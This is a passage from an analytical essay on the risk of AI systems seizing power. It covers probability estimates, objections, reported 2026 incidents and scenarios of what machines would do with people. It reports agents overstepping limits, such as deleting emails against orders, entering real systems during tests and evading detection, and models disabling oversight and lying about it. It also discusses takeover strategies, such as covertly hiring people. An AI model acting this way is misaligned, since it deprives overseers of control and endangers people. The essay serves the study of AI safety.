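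An agent also has to consider the risk of failure. Suppose it values its present situation at 0.9, total control at 1, and failure at 0. Trying to take control is worth it only if the chance of success is above 90%. A weak system with these goals would behave well, but it might stop once it became strong enough or people gave it enough access. Carlsmith makes a similar point about systems already in use, which might cooperate for a long time because openly seeking power wasn't yet worth the risk that people would notice and correct them. Good behaviour by today's agents is therefore weaker evidence about much stronger ones than it seems.

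### Six probabilities

Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had come true. He considered systems that can outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that can also make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. The last two columns of the table show the effect of moving each of his first five figures by ten percentage points.

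| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
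| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 2% | 12% |

None of these changes is large, but the highest result is nearly seven times the lowest. Using his own low and high estimates for the steps, Carlsmith got results ranging from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Someone who is now certain of the first two steps and accepts his original figures for the rest gets almost 10%.

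Multiplying the probabilities of many steps may give too low an answer, because people hesitate to put any step near 100% and every extra step lowers the product. Carlsmith tested this with a three-step version (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gave about 5%. He admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps, so the agreement is weak evidence. The estimate may also be too low because the conclusion could come true without some of the steps. However, he notes that the people he discusses these questions with most already worry about them, which could bias his estimate upward.

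The figures are guesses, as he acknowledges. They are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. LeCun and Pinker, for example, could accept the first two steps and assign the later ones probabilities close to zero.

### Evolution and the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2018 that the human drive to dominate comes from natural selection, in which our ancestors competed for resources and mates. He saw no reason to expect this drive in AI systems, which have no such ancestry. LeCun sees no reason to build machines that want to preserve themselves, and thinks AI would have no desire to take control.

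The argument that machines lack a drive to dominate is a good reply to films in which robots hate people, but not to instrumental convergence, which assumes only a goal that power would help achieve. John Browne, a former head of the oil company BP, doubts that AGI will arrive soon, if ever. Yet in Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI* he agrees with Bostrom that the gravest risk from such a system would be its "dogged pursuit of set objectives" at the expense of everything else. He quotes Russell's comparison with someone who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, gets exactly that, and regrets it.

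Pinker's argument still has some force. People often want far more power than their other goals require, and a machine without that appetite might stop at a modest amount. However, if developers keep the versions that compete best and discard the rest, that is also a form of selection. It would mostly favour what customers want, which could include getting results by any means available.

### Wanting money without robbing a bank

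Another objection is that agents won't necessarily seek power just because it is useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument for fearing takeover therefore has to show that agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, not just that they would find power useful or pursue some of it.

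Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be somewhat misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ from the ones people want them to have. But a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would hardly be dangerous. He thinks the well-known examples of badly wrong goals come mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand far more of what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, to imagine that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

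But Thorstad's bank example works because he has scruples, and the dispute is over whether machines will have scruples that hold under pressure. A model's answer to a moral question shows that it can recognise the right action, not that an agent built on it will take that action during a task. Thorstad also asks for evidence that a wide range of agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, whereas Carlsmith's argument requires only that some would. If companies run millions of agents, even a rare tendency to seek power this way could be enough, provided the other agents and their owners couldn't stop the few that had it.

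In a related criticism, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would bias agents towards certain choices without guaranteeing any of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the convergence thesis against him, but concedes that knowing only the direction of the effect, not its size, gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### What agents did in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some evidence of how agents behave when a rule conflicts with their task. In February Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting them and continued after she told it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when she later asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. The rule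 had apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory when it processed her very large inbox, so this may have been a failure of memory rather than of goals.

More serious cases came from the AI companies' own tests. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes how OpenAI's models gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Anthropic found four cases in which its models had entered real systems without permission during security tests. Another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service while looking for public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen personal information. By May, a METR database held 44 cases in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent, and in some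 of them the agents had tried to avoid detection.

These incidents support one part of the takeover argument, because they show agents overstepping limits without being told to and without any sign of malice. In the Australian case, the model used access as a means to get statistics, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nothing in these accounts shows an agent trying to keep its access for later use or pursuing a long-term plan of its own. Thorstad says nobody has closed the gap between breaking a rule to finish a task and seeking permanent control over people.

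Some cases were closer to ordinary mistakes. In March, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an agent posted advice on an internal forum without approval from the employee using it. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive data they had no permission to see. In September, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and sent the buyer the reviewer's address. The reviewer had given it standing permission without realising what that covered.

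We don't know how often AI agents exceed their authority in normal use. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents doing so in 19.2% of test runs, but that rate depends on the tasks the researchers chose. Companies discover and disclose incidents selectively, and nobody publishes the number of times agents stayed within their limits. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* ranks these risks among the most pressing problems in the world but calls the empirical support "far from definitive".

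### Could they succeed?

In February, before most of these incidents came to light, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape control, but not at levels that would allow it. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. The report found such behaviour only in simple forms and mostly in laboratories, but agents have since got into real systems. At the time of the report, agents still lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks of companies that rent out computers. A takeover would still require agents to combine many abilities over a long period while people tried to stop them.

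Experts disagree widely about whether machines will ever take control. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people might also deliberately release highly autonomous systems, in which case the systems would not need to escape.

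In *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*, Prescott, a neuroscientist who directs a robotics centre at the University of Sheffield, argues that people will not face a rogue system alone. He expects people to use every improvement in AI to improve themselves, so a hostile machine would have to outwit people together with all their loyal machines. His evidence was that teams of people and computers played better chess than either could alone. This was true when he wrote, around 2015, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

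The argument depends on the machines being loyal. It doesn't really need the chess example, because loyal machines could defend us even if we contributed nothing to their skill. Defenders and attackers trained by the same methods may share the same faults. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models communicated with one another through channels they weren't supposed to use. Carlsmith adds that making a system safe may be expensive or make it less capable, which would put people using safe systems at a disadvantage against a system without such limits.

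Competition between companies makes a takeover harder, because a system that attempted one would have to defeat its rivals or win them over. But competition also gives each company a reason to hurry. If several systems fought over computers and money, people could lose control even if none of the systems won.

Carlsmith thinks people might well correct a series of failures before they became catastrophic. High-profile nuclear accidents led to less use of nuclear power, and societies have largely refused to clone humans. The events of 2026 partly fit this pattern, because OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their incidents with stricter isolation and more monitoring. However, people can only correct failures they notice, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had taken months to discover two newly disclosed incidents it rated "critical".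 If AI is also speeding up its own development, the systems' abilities could change a lot during such a delay.

### Machines still need people

An AI system runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. People do nearly all the work of replacing the chips and running the buildings, along with the mining, transport and construction this requires. A system that got rid of people today would soon stop running. Robots could eventually do this work instead, and their numbers are growing quickly.

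Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* puts Chinese shipments of humanoid robots at 14,400 in 2025, about 80% of the world's total, which implies around 18,000 worldwide. Worldwide shipments were over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), which cites the research firm Counterpoint. Counts differ a lot for the first half of 2026. Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) gives a headline total of 22,000, while 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) gives a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone.

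Many of these robots greet visitors in shops and amusement parks. Vedomosti reports that their use in factories and warehouses is still mostly experimental, although Counterpoint expects more growth there in early 2027. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts workshop where a humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker. Its success rate is just above 98%, so at 90 parts an hour it could fail nearly twice an hour. According to the article, harder jobs in car manufacturing, such as welding and fitting wiring, are at least eight years away.

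Some robots already do work that AI systems depend on. At a Shanghai trade fair this autumn, AgiBot showed a robot inserting optical parts in a data centre, and Flexiv showed robotic arms plugging memory cards into servers. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that a factory in the city already uses the memory-card system. These narrow tasks in tidy surroundings are much easier than repairing a flooded substation.

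If the world ships about 55,000 humanoid robots this year and shipments triple every year, they will pass 100 million a year, slightly more than the world's output of motor vehicles, in about seven years. If shipments double every year, this will take about eleven years. Growth from such a small base rarely continues that long, because manufacturers would have to build thousands of factories and find enough customers. The robots would also need to be much better than today's. Still, the calculation suggests that machines could depend much less on people for physical work within decades, and conceivably sooner if AI systems help to design the robots.

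Even before then, a system could need people's work without having to obey them. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the most destructive people in history were not the strongest, and gained power by persuading others. A system with money could hire electricians, who might not know that a machine was employing them. If they found out, they could refuse to work, but they would have to refuse together, and the system could offer to pay whoever stayed.

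## Whether people would be killed, kept or left alone

If machines took control, they could kill people, keep them or ignore them. Their choice would depend mainly on their goals and on how much they would have to give up to spare us. The second is easier to estimate.

### Death as a side effect

People have wiped out many species without wanting them dead, by destroying their habitat to grow crops or build towns. Kokotajlo warned that we could lose our own habitat to AI systems in the same way. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with its founder, Yudkowsky, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if machines use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us.

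In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares imagines a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to people and has goals that more energy would help it achieve. It could burn plants and animals for energy even while collecting far more from the Sun. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, we would freeze even if it never touched us. It would also have a reason not to leave us unsupervised, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another.

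Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings, replied that pollution from rapid industrial growth is a more likely cause of death than a darkened Sun. Waste heat alone could be lethal. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, roughly one part in 6,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If machines doubled that power use every year, their waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight in less than 13 years and, by the simplest estimate, make the planet about 50°C hotter.

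The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) answers the objection that AI might keep people around, as people still keep horses. According to its page *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and the same fall in the human population would be the worst event in history. The horses that remained were still useful or had owners who loved them.

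A machine might love people too, or at least enjoy having them around. But if people could have made artificial horses that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride, fewer real horses would have survived. A machine that liked human company could likewise build something whose company it liked more. People did this when they bred wolves into dogs. So a machine that wanted pets might not choose people as they are.

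The argument works if the machine values some quality that people have, because something else could have more of it. A machine that cared about particular people wouldn't replace them for that reason, just as someone who loves her old dog won't exchange it for a better-behaved puppy.

### One part in two billion

Some people expect machines to spare us because space is so large that they won't need the Earth. By leaving the Earth its sunlight, machines would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at the Earth's distance, d, its light covers a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of area πr², so its share of the light is r²/(4d²). With r = 6.4 million metres and d = 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10^−10.

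Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares expecting a superintelligence to spare the Earth's sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77. Arnault had $170 billion, and $77 is the same share of his wealth as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. He could easily afford to send you the money, but he won't. A machine that left a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth would have slightly less energy for its goals, so it would leave one only if those goals included the survival of something on Earth.

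This argument is right that the size of the Sun gives an indifferent machine no reason to spare us, but the Sun's size does affect how much a machine would have to care about us to do so. Let c be the share of its resources that sparing us would take, and k the value it puts on our survival, as a share of the value it puts on everything else it could do with those resources. It spares us if k is greater than c. If c is one part in 2.2 billion, a machine with k equal to one part in a million would still spare us if doing so took nearly 2,200 times as many resources. Yudkowsky's indifferent machine has k equal to zero, so it would not spare us if doing so took any resources at all.

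Arnault could grant about 2.2 billion requests for $77 before running out of money, and Yudkowsky points out that there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. A machine that picked its causes at random would therefore be unlikely to pick human survival. But people are hardly a random cause for a machine that they built and trained on their own writing. The machine would be very familiar with the idea of human survival, though it wouldn't necessarily have that as a goal.

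Keeping the Earth habitable would slow the machines' industry down as well as leave them less sunlight. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so machines that aimed to use them would permanently lose some through any delay. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of what the machines could eventually use.

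People might also hope to trade for the sunlight they need. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently, because each can concentrate on what it is relatively good at. Yudkowsky replies that Ricardo's calculation assumes both countries go on existing. A horse's work was still worth something after the car arrived, but often less than the cost of its hay. Similarly, the sunlight that keeps us alive might be worth more to the machines than anything we could make with it.

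### Would slight concern be enough?

The dispute is therefore mostly about the chance that machines would care a little. A 2024 post on LessWrong, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, collects a long debate about this between Christiano and Soares. Christiano starts from the only intelligent species we can observe. People do care somewhat about weaker creatures, and he thinks they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting what such creatures want. A machine a million times less kind would still spend a trillionth. (A trillionth of what the world now produces in a year is roughly $100.)

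Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, couldn't track exactly who was related to whom, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano answers that these are several separate ways for kindness to arise, which makes kindness look less like a fluke. Machines are subject to similar influences, because they learn from the writing of people who value kindness, and their training rewards them for at least seeming kind.

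Christiano finds one opposing argument more convincing. The argument is that evolution shaped people while they were still fairly stupid, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept selecting them as they grew cleverer, whereas developers do keep training AI systems as they improve. Christiano thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage in training, which it may not be.

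Soares grants that a trillionth of the machine's resources could give people a good life, if it cared about us in exactly the right way. But it could ruin us while trying to satisfy our wishes, for example by granting them all without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of the world. A machine that wanted to satisfy a baby's present preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a machine that wanted to preserve us might still want to edit us, much as a conservationist might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature. *Niceness is unnatural*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that people might not recognise the niceness of a very different mind.

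Christiano answered that people who want to help a creature try something else when they see that it hates what they are doing. They don't need a complete theory of its welfare to notice that it would rather not die. Soares partly accepted this, and said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a machine with the wrong goals would keep people and warp them rather than kill them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was less persuaded. He thinks a mind that thought about kindness for long enough might decide to be kind to some idealised version of people rather than to those who happened to be alive.

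Soares's and Habryka's examples show that surviving because machines had some concern for us could be unpleasant, or that the machines might keep something that only resembles us. They don't show that machines would have no concern for us.

### When the price goes up

Machines' slight concern for people would do little to protect them while machines were still fighting for control. Killing people might make a takeover easier, and Greenblatt thinks a weaker system would be more likely to need to do so. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die is a war between AI systems. A delay of a few days to spare people would make almost no difference to machines as a whole, but it could make one of them lose the war. That machine would give up far more than one part in two billion by sparing people.

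A machine might also be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or never get round to something it cares about so little. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on minor priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work.

He puts the chance that machines would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would fail at about 20%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly 70% for a slight motive that exists and works. He then allows for stronger concern and for machines that don't want to expand quickly, and gets these chances of human extinction after a takeover:

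| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Machines that actively want to kill people or change them completely | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |
| All causes | About 25% |

He also expects about half of the people then alive to die, on average across outcomes. He counts people as dead if a machine changes them against their will into extremely different people. Christiano also gives about 50%, though for a slightly different outcome, the death of billions. Soares said he was unsure whether he would put the probability of his view, that the machines' kind of concern wouldn't help us, above 90%.

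These numbers depend mostly on the first one, the 85% chance of any concern for people. A reader of Greenblatt's essay put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. Using 15% instead lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and works from about 70% to 12%, and most people would probably die. No experiment has measured the first number, and two careful people who accept nearly all the same arguments can give estimates that differ almost sixfold.

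### What use would people be?

Machines that cared nothing for people might still keep them for a purpose. Stock thinks people already make excellent servants for AI, and that machines could also keep them as insurance against a crisis the machines hadn't anticipated. He also expects machines to prefer space, because they work best in a cold vacuum and water is bad for them. However, a vacuum makes computers harder to cool, since heat can leave them only as radiation. Even if machines preferred to live in space, they could still take the Earth's sunlight and materials.

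People might not stay useful as servants either, because robots could take over their work. Stock also describes how an AI could get rid of us if it wanted to. It would wait a century while people built robots and trained them to do everything people now do, and then switch itself off without warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would be useful to a superintelligence for long. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they note that doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients worse than the AI does alone. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they are equally sceptical of plans to make machines value something that people happen to provide. Musk's company xAI, for example, hopes that an AI that cares about truth and curiosity will keep people because they discover truths and are interesting.

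A machine might still spare some people out of curiosity. If it wanted to understand minds, or how it came to exist, humans would be the only species of their kind it could study. But it might need only a few thousand of them, just as a researcher who studies fruit flies doesn't need every fruit fly in the world, and those people would probably have little say in how they lived. The discussion of *Living with AGI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a scenario in which a machine keeps people as a precaution but controls their births and engineers them to be happy.

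A stranger possibility is that the machines might keep us, or recordings of our brains, to sell to aliens. This could be worthwhile if they expected to meet alien civilisations and some of those aliens valued people. Soares finds this plausible and calls one version an alien zoo, though he doubts that most people who ask why an AI would kill them find it comforting. Greenblatt takes payment by others more seriously as a reason for survival. It would require only a few buyers somewhere, but nobody has evidence that they exist.

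### The zookeeper and the protector god

Max Tegmark described a dozen possible futures with superintelligence in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In the one he calls "zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some people around, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. It might keep them because they are interesting and need few resources, the same reasons people keep pandas. The people would probably be safe, well fed and healthy. But the AI would run the zoo mainly for its own purposes, just as today's zoos suit visitors better than pandas.

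In the "protector god" scenario, an AI that is nearly all-knowing and all-powerful looks after people's happiness. It intervenes only in ways that let them feel in control of their own lives, and hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. It could prevent a war by making one general's order go astray. It would have to let some avoidable suffering happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal its existence.

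With a machine as their protector god, people might grow their own food, hold elections and quarrel about history, which captives in a zoo could not do in the same way. But in both cases, people would live only as long as the machine allowed.

Greenblatt estimates that an AI would need more resources to preserve the Earth than to keep people in shelters after destroying the rest of the environment, and fewer still to run digital copies of their brains. Yudkowsky's figure for the power that eight billion human bodies use, 800 gigawatts, is an even smaller share of the Sun's output.

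| What the machine provides | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| The Earth's usual sunlight | 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |
| A preserved Earth while industry expands | Probably less than 1 part in a billion of all the resources it could ever reach |
| Digital copies of people | Perhaps 1 part in a trillion of those resources |
| The energy human bodies use | 1 part in 480 trillion of the Sun's output |

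(Growing food takes much more energy than the last row allows, because plants and animals waste most of it.)

The less a machine cared about us, the less our lives would resemble the ones we have now. A machine willing to give up a billionth of its resources might leave us the Earth, while one willing to give up only a trillionth might put us in an enclosure or a computer. The slight concern that Christiano thinks likely could lead to something closer to a zoo than to life under a protector god, unless the machine also cared what we thought of our living conditions.

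It seems less likely that machines would leave us entirely alone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers a future in which machines care slightly about people's welfare, and people survive but never regain power. People might then run their own affairs on Earth, or even own a small part of space. But Soares's point about a second superintelligence would still apply, so the machines would probably watch our laboratories and forbid some kinds of research. One commenter on Soares's post argued that assigning several superintelligent police officers to each person wouldn't take many resources compared with keeping the person alive.

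### How people treat animals

People already have other species in their power, and treat them very differently depending on what they want from them.

| Animals | What people want | What happens to the animals |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | Company | They get food and medicine, and their owners usually decide whether they breed |
| Zoo animals | Display, study, breeding | They are safe from predators, but have little space and no way out |
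| Livestock | Meat, milk, eggs | They are very numerous, and most have short lives |
| Wild gorillas | Mainly that they survive | They live much as before, where people protect the forest |

A species can be numerous and still live badly. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one, but a chicken on a meat farm usually dies at around six weeks old. Efforts to preserve a species don't always protect its individual members either. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe, Marius, because its breeding programme already had enough animals with similar genes. A machine trying to preserve humanity could use the same reasoning to justify killing a particular person.

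Mountain gorillas are a more hopeful example. Their numbers have risen from about 600 in the late 1980s to over 1,000, because governments and charities pay for guards and vets. Protecting them is expensive, since farmers nearby need land. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that the species now in danger are those that are expensive to preserve. If preserving people would really take only one part in two billion of a superintelligence's resources, that is a much smaller share than we spend on gorillas.

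Machines would lack some of our reasons for treating animals as we do. Evolution made people respond to babies, which is partly why they find puppies appealing, and they eat pigs because they need food. A machine might treat us less cruelly than we treat animals because it wouldn't want to eat us, or it might kill us more readily because nothing about us appealed to it.

People also train the machines, an opportunity gorillas never had with us, but it may be hard to use well. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to align people with the ants' interests, and writes fictional memoirs by those people, one of whom is building a bridge for the colony. He finds no version that would completely satisfy the ants. They can't imagine most of what people could do, so they can't say in advance how people should use those abilities.

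The reader who doubted Greenblatt's estimate also argues that if we could make machines care about us properly, they wouldn't take over, so a takeover would be evidence that the design had failed. But the failure could be partial. Developers might produce a machine that wants to run the world but doesn't want anybody hurt, much as parents may raise a son who ignores their advice but would never let them starve.

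### A kind master

If the machine were kind, being its pet might not sound so bad. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that it would be a disaster anyway. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, relies on the work of Philip Pettit, who revived an old republican idea of freedom. On this view, a slave whose master always lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. The argument has four steps:

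1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. It isn't enough that nobody does interfere.
2. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if it has to respect their interests as they see them, which requires that they can challenge its decisions and stop it.
3. People could not stop a superintelligence, however kind it was.
4. So a kind superintelligence would be their master, and they would not be free.

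Laws don't necessarily make citizens unfree, because in a working democracy people can argue against a law, vote out the government that passed it and, in the last resort, overthrow the state. Pettit suggests a test for freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks we would fail it with a superintelligence. Even if it had always treated us well, we would have good reason to keep pleasing it, as dogs please the people who feed them.

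Sparrow argues that a machine that interfered only for our own good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He also considers a machine that asks what we want before it acts, like a civil service that carries out the decisions of a parliament. This would be better, but people still could not make it obey if it stopped listening.

The hardest case for him is a machine that will certainly never want to harm us. He admits that this case stretches our ideas of freedom to their limits, but he insists that people would still be unfree as long as the machine could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be safe from its will only if its design made such a wish impossible, and he doubts that anyone could build this into a superintelligence. A machine with permanently fixed goals might also be stuck with a mistaken idea of what is good for us.

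Many philosophers reject the first step. In Isaiah Berlin's account of negative liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody actually prevents them from doing what they want. By that standard, people under a protector god could be freer than they are now, because it might remove the human bullies who interfere with them. Sparrow replies that this account hides the effects of unequal power, which employees of a capricious boss feel even on days when he leaves them alone.

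Someone who accepts all four steps can still think that other things matter besides freedom. About 60 million people die each year, and a kind superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. A dying patient could reasonably choose to live under such a machine, and so could someone whose government already imprisons people at will. Sparrow allows that we should perhaps agree to become AI's pets in some circumstances, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. The benefits might be that great. But the patient's choice would also put everybody else under the machine, probably for ever, so her consent wouldn't be enough.

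Institutions might instead make the third step false. People could divide power among several AI systems from different makers, have each system check the others, and keep some decisions, such as those about the power supply, for themselves. If this worked, no machine could interfere with people at will. Sparrow notes that writers on superintelligence generally assume a superintelligent machine could defeat any human attempt to limit it. If they are right, rules that only people enforced would be useless.

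Rules that machines enforced on one another might last longer. A frail old man can keep his house although his neighbours are stronger, because they want the law to protect their houses too. Machines that relied on agreements among themselves might also honour one with people, because a machine that broke it would look less trustworthy to the others. But European settlers kept their contracts with one another while breaking treaties with Native Americans, whose land they wanted and who could do little to punish them.

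## Dependence on machines that have not taken control

Governments and companies tend to treat people better when they need something from those people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need does much to keep modern societies roughly in line with what people want, and that AI could remove it. The argument doesn't require a sudden takeover or any machine that seeks power. People could lose their influence over how the world runs even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

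### If nobody needed our work

People influence an economy or a state by voting, striking, protesting and choosing what to buy, and also by doing nearly all the work. The influence that comes from doing the work is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. For example, a dictator who wants to clear a square needs soldiers willing to do it.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour, a share that has hardly changed in a century. People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and growers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want wages. If machines did most of the work, most wages would stop. Companies would then have less reason to supply coffee and more reason to supply whatever the machines and their owners were buying.

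This can happen even if no company wants it. A company that makes a person approve every decision will lose business to a rival whose software decides in a second. Young people won't spend ten years training for work they expect machines to take over, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to buy machines. People may get no early warning from falling wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over the last ones.

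States need people as well. They rely largely on taxes from people's work, and they have needed educated workers and willing soldiers to keep up with other states. This helps explain why governments built schools and extended the vote. Rulers who rely on oil revenue can pay off the army and the elite without taxing the public, so they have less reason to listen to it. Profits from AI could have the same effect in many more countries. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and help the authorities stop protests before they start.

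Even ideas have needed people to survive and spread, so an ideology that ruins the society that believes in it tends to die out with that society. This limits the harm it can do, but the limit would disappear if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text can now bring out a similar personality in other companies' models.

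The obvious remedy for lost wages, taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income, would make people depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the remedy for one weakness makes people rely more on an institution that AI is also weakening.

The loss might be comfortable at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output grows tenfold while the share that serves people falls from all of it to a fifth. People would have twice as much as before, but four-fifths of the economy would serve something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system they neither understand nor influence.

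Pensioners are a difficulty for this argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and machines might replace these people too. Institutions can evidently outlast the needs that produced them, but no country has ever tried to do without its people's work altogether.

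*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from 2026, objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose ground. Mass unemployment could easily interrupt that progress, for instance by bringing to power a government that banned some uses of AI. Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to organise such a response, because the companies that profit from replacing them would spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

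### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a very different future in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption depends on how fast companies reorganise, regulators write rules and workers learn. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the main economic effects to take decades, and to take longest in areas where mistakes can kill people.

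In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and more and more jobs to involve controlling AI, much as factory work changed from making things by hand to running machines. Companies would have commercial reasons to keep control, because a system that nobody can control is a poor product. The self-driving car industry fits this argument so far. Uber and Cruise both gave up their robotaxi projects after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

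Adoption has been fast by some measures. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users within three years of its release, and Zvi reports that purchases through AI agents recently grew 80-fold in three months. But the purchases started from a tiny base, and people can ask a chatbot for a recipe every week without reorganising their lives around it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly argue that a normal technology spreads this way at first.

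The stronger reply is that gradual disempowerment could also take decades. Institutions might use that time to keep people in charge or to learn how to manage without them. Slow change gives people a chance to object, but competition would keep pushing institutions to rely on people less.

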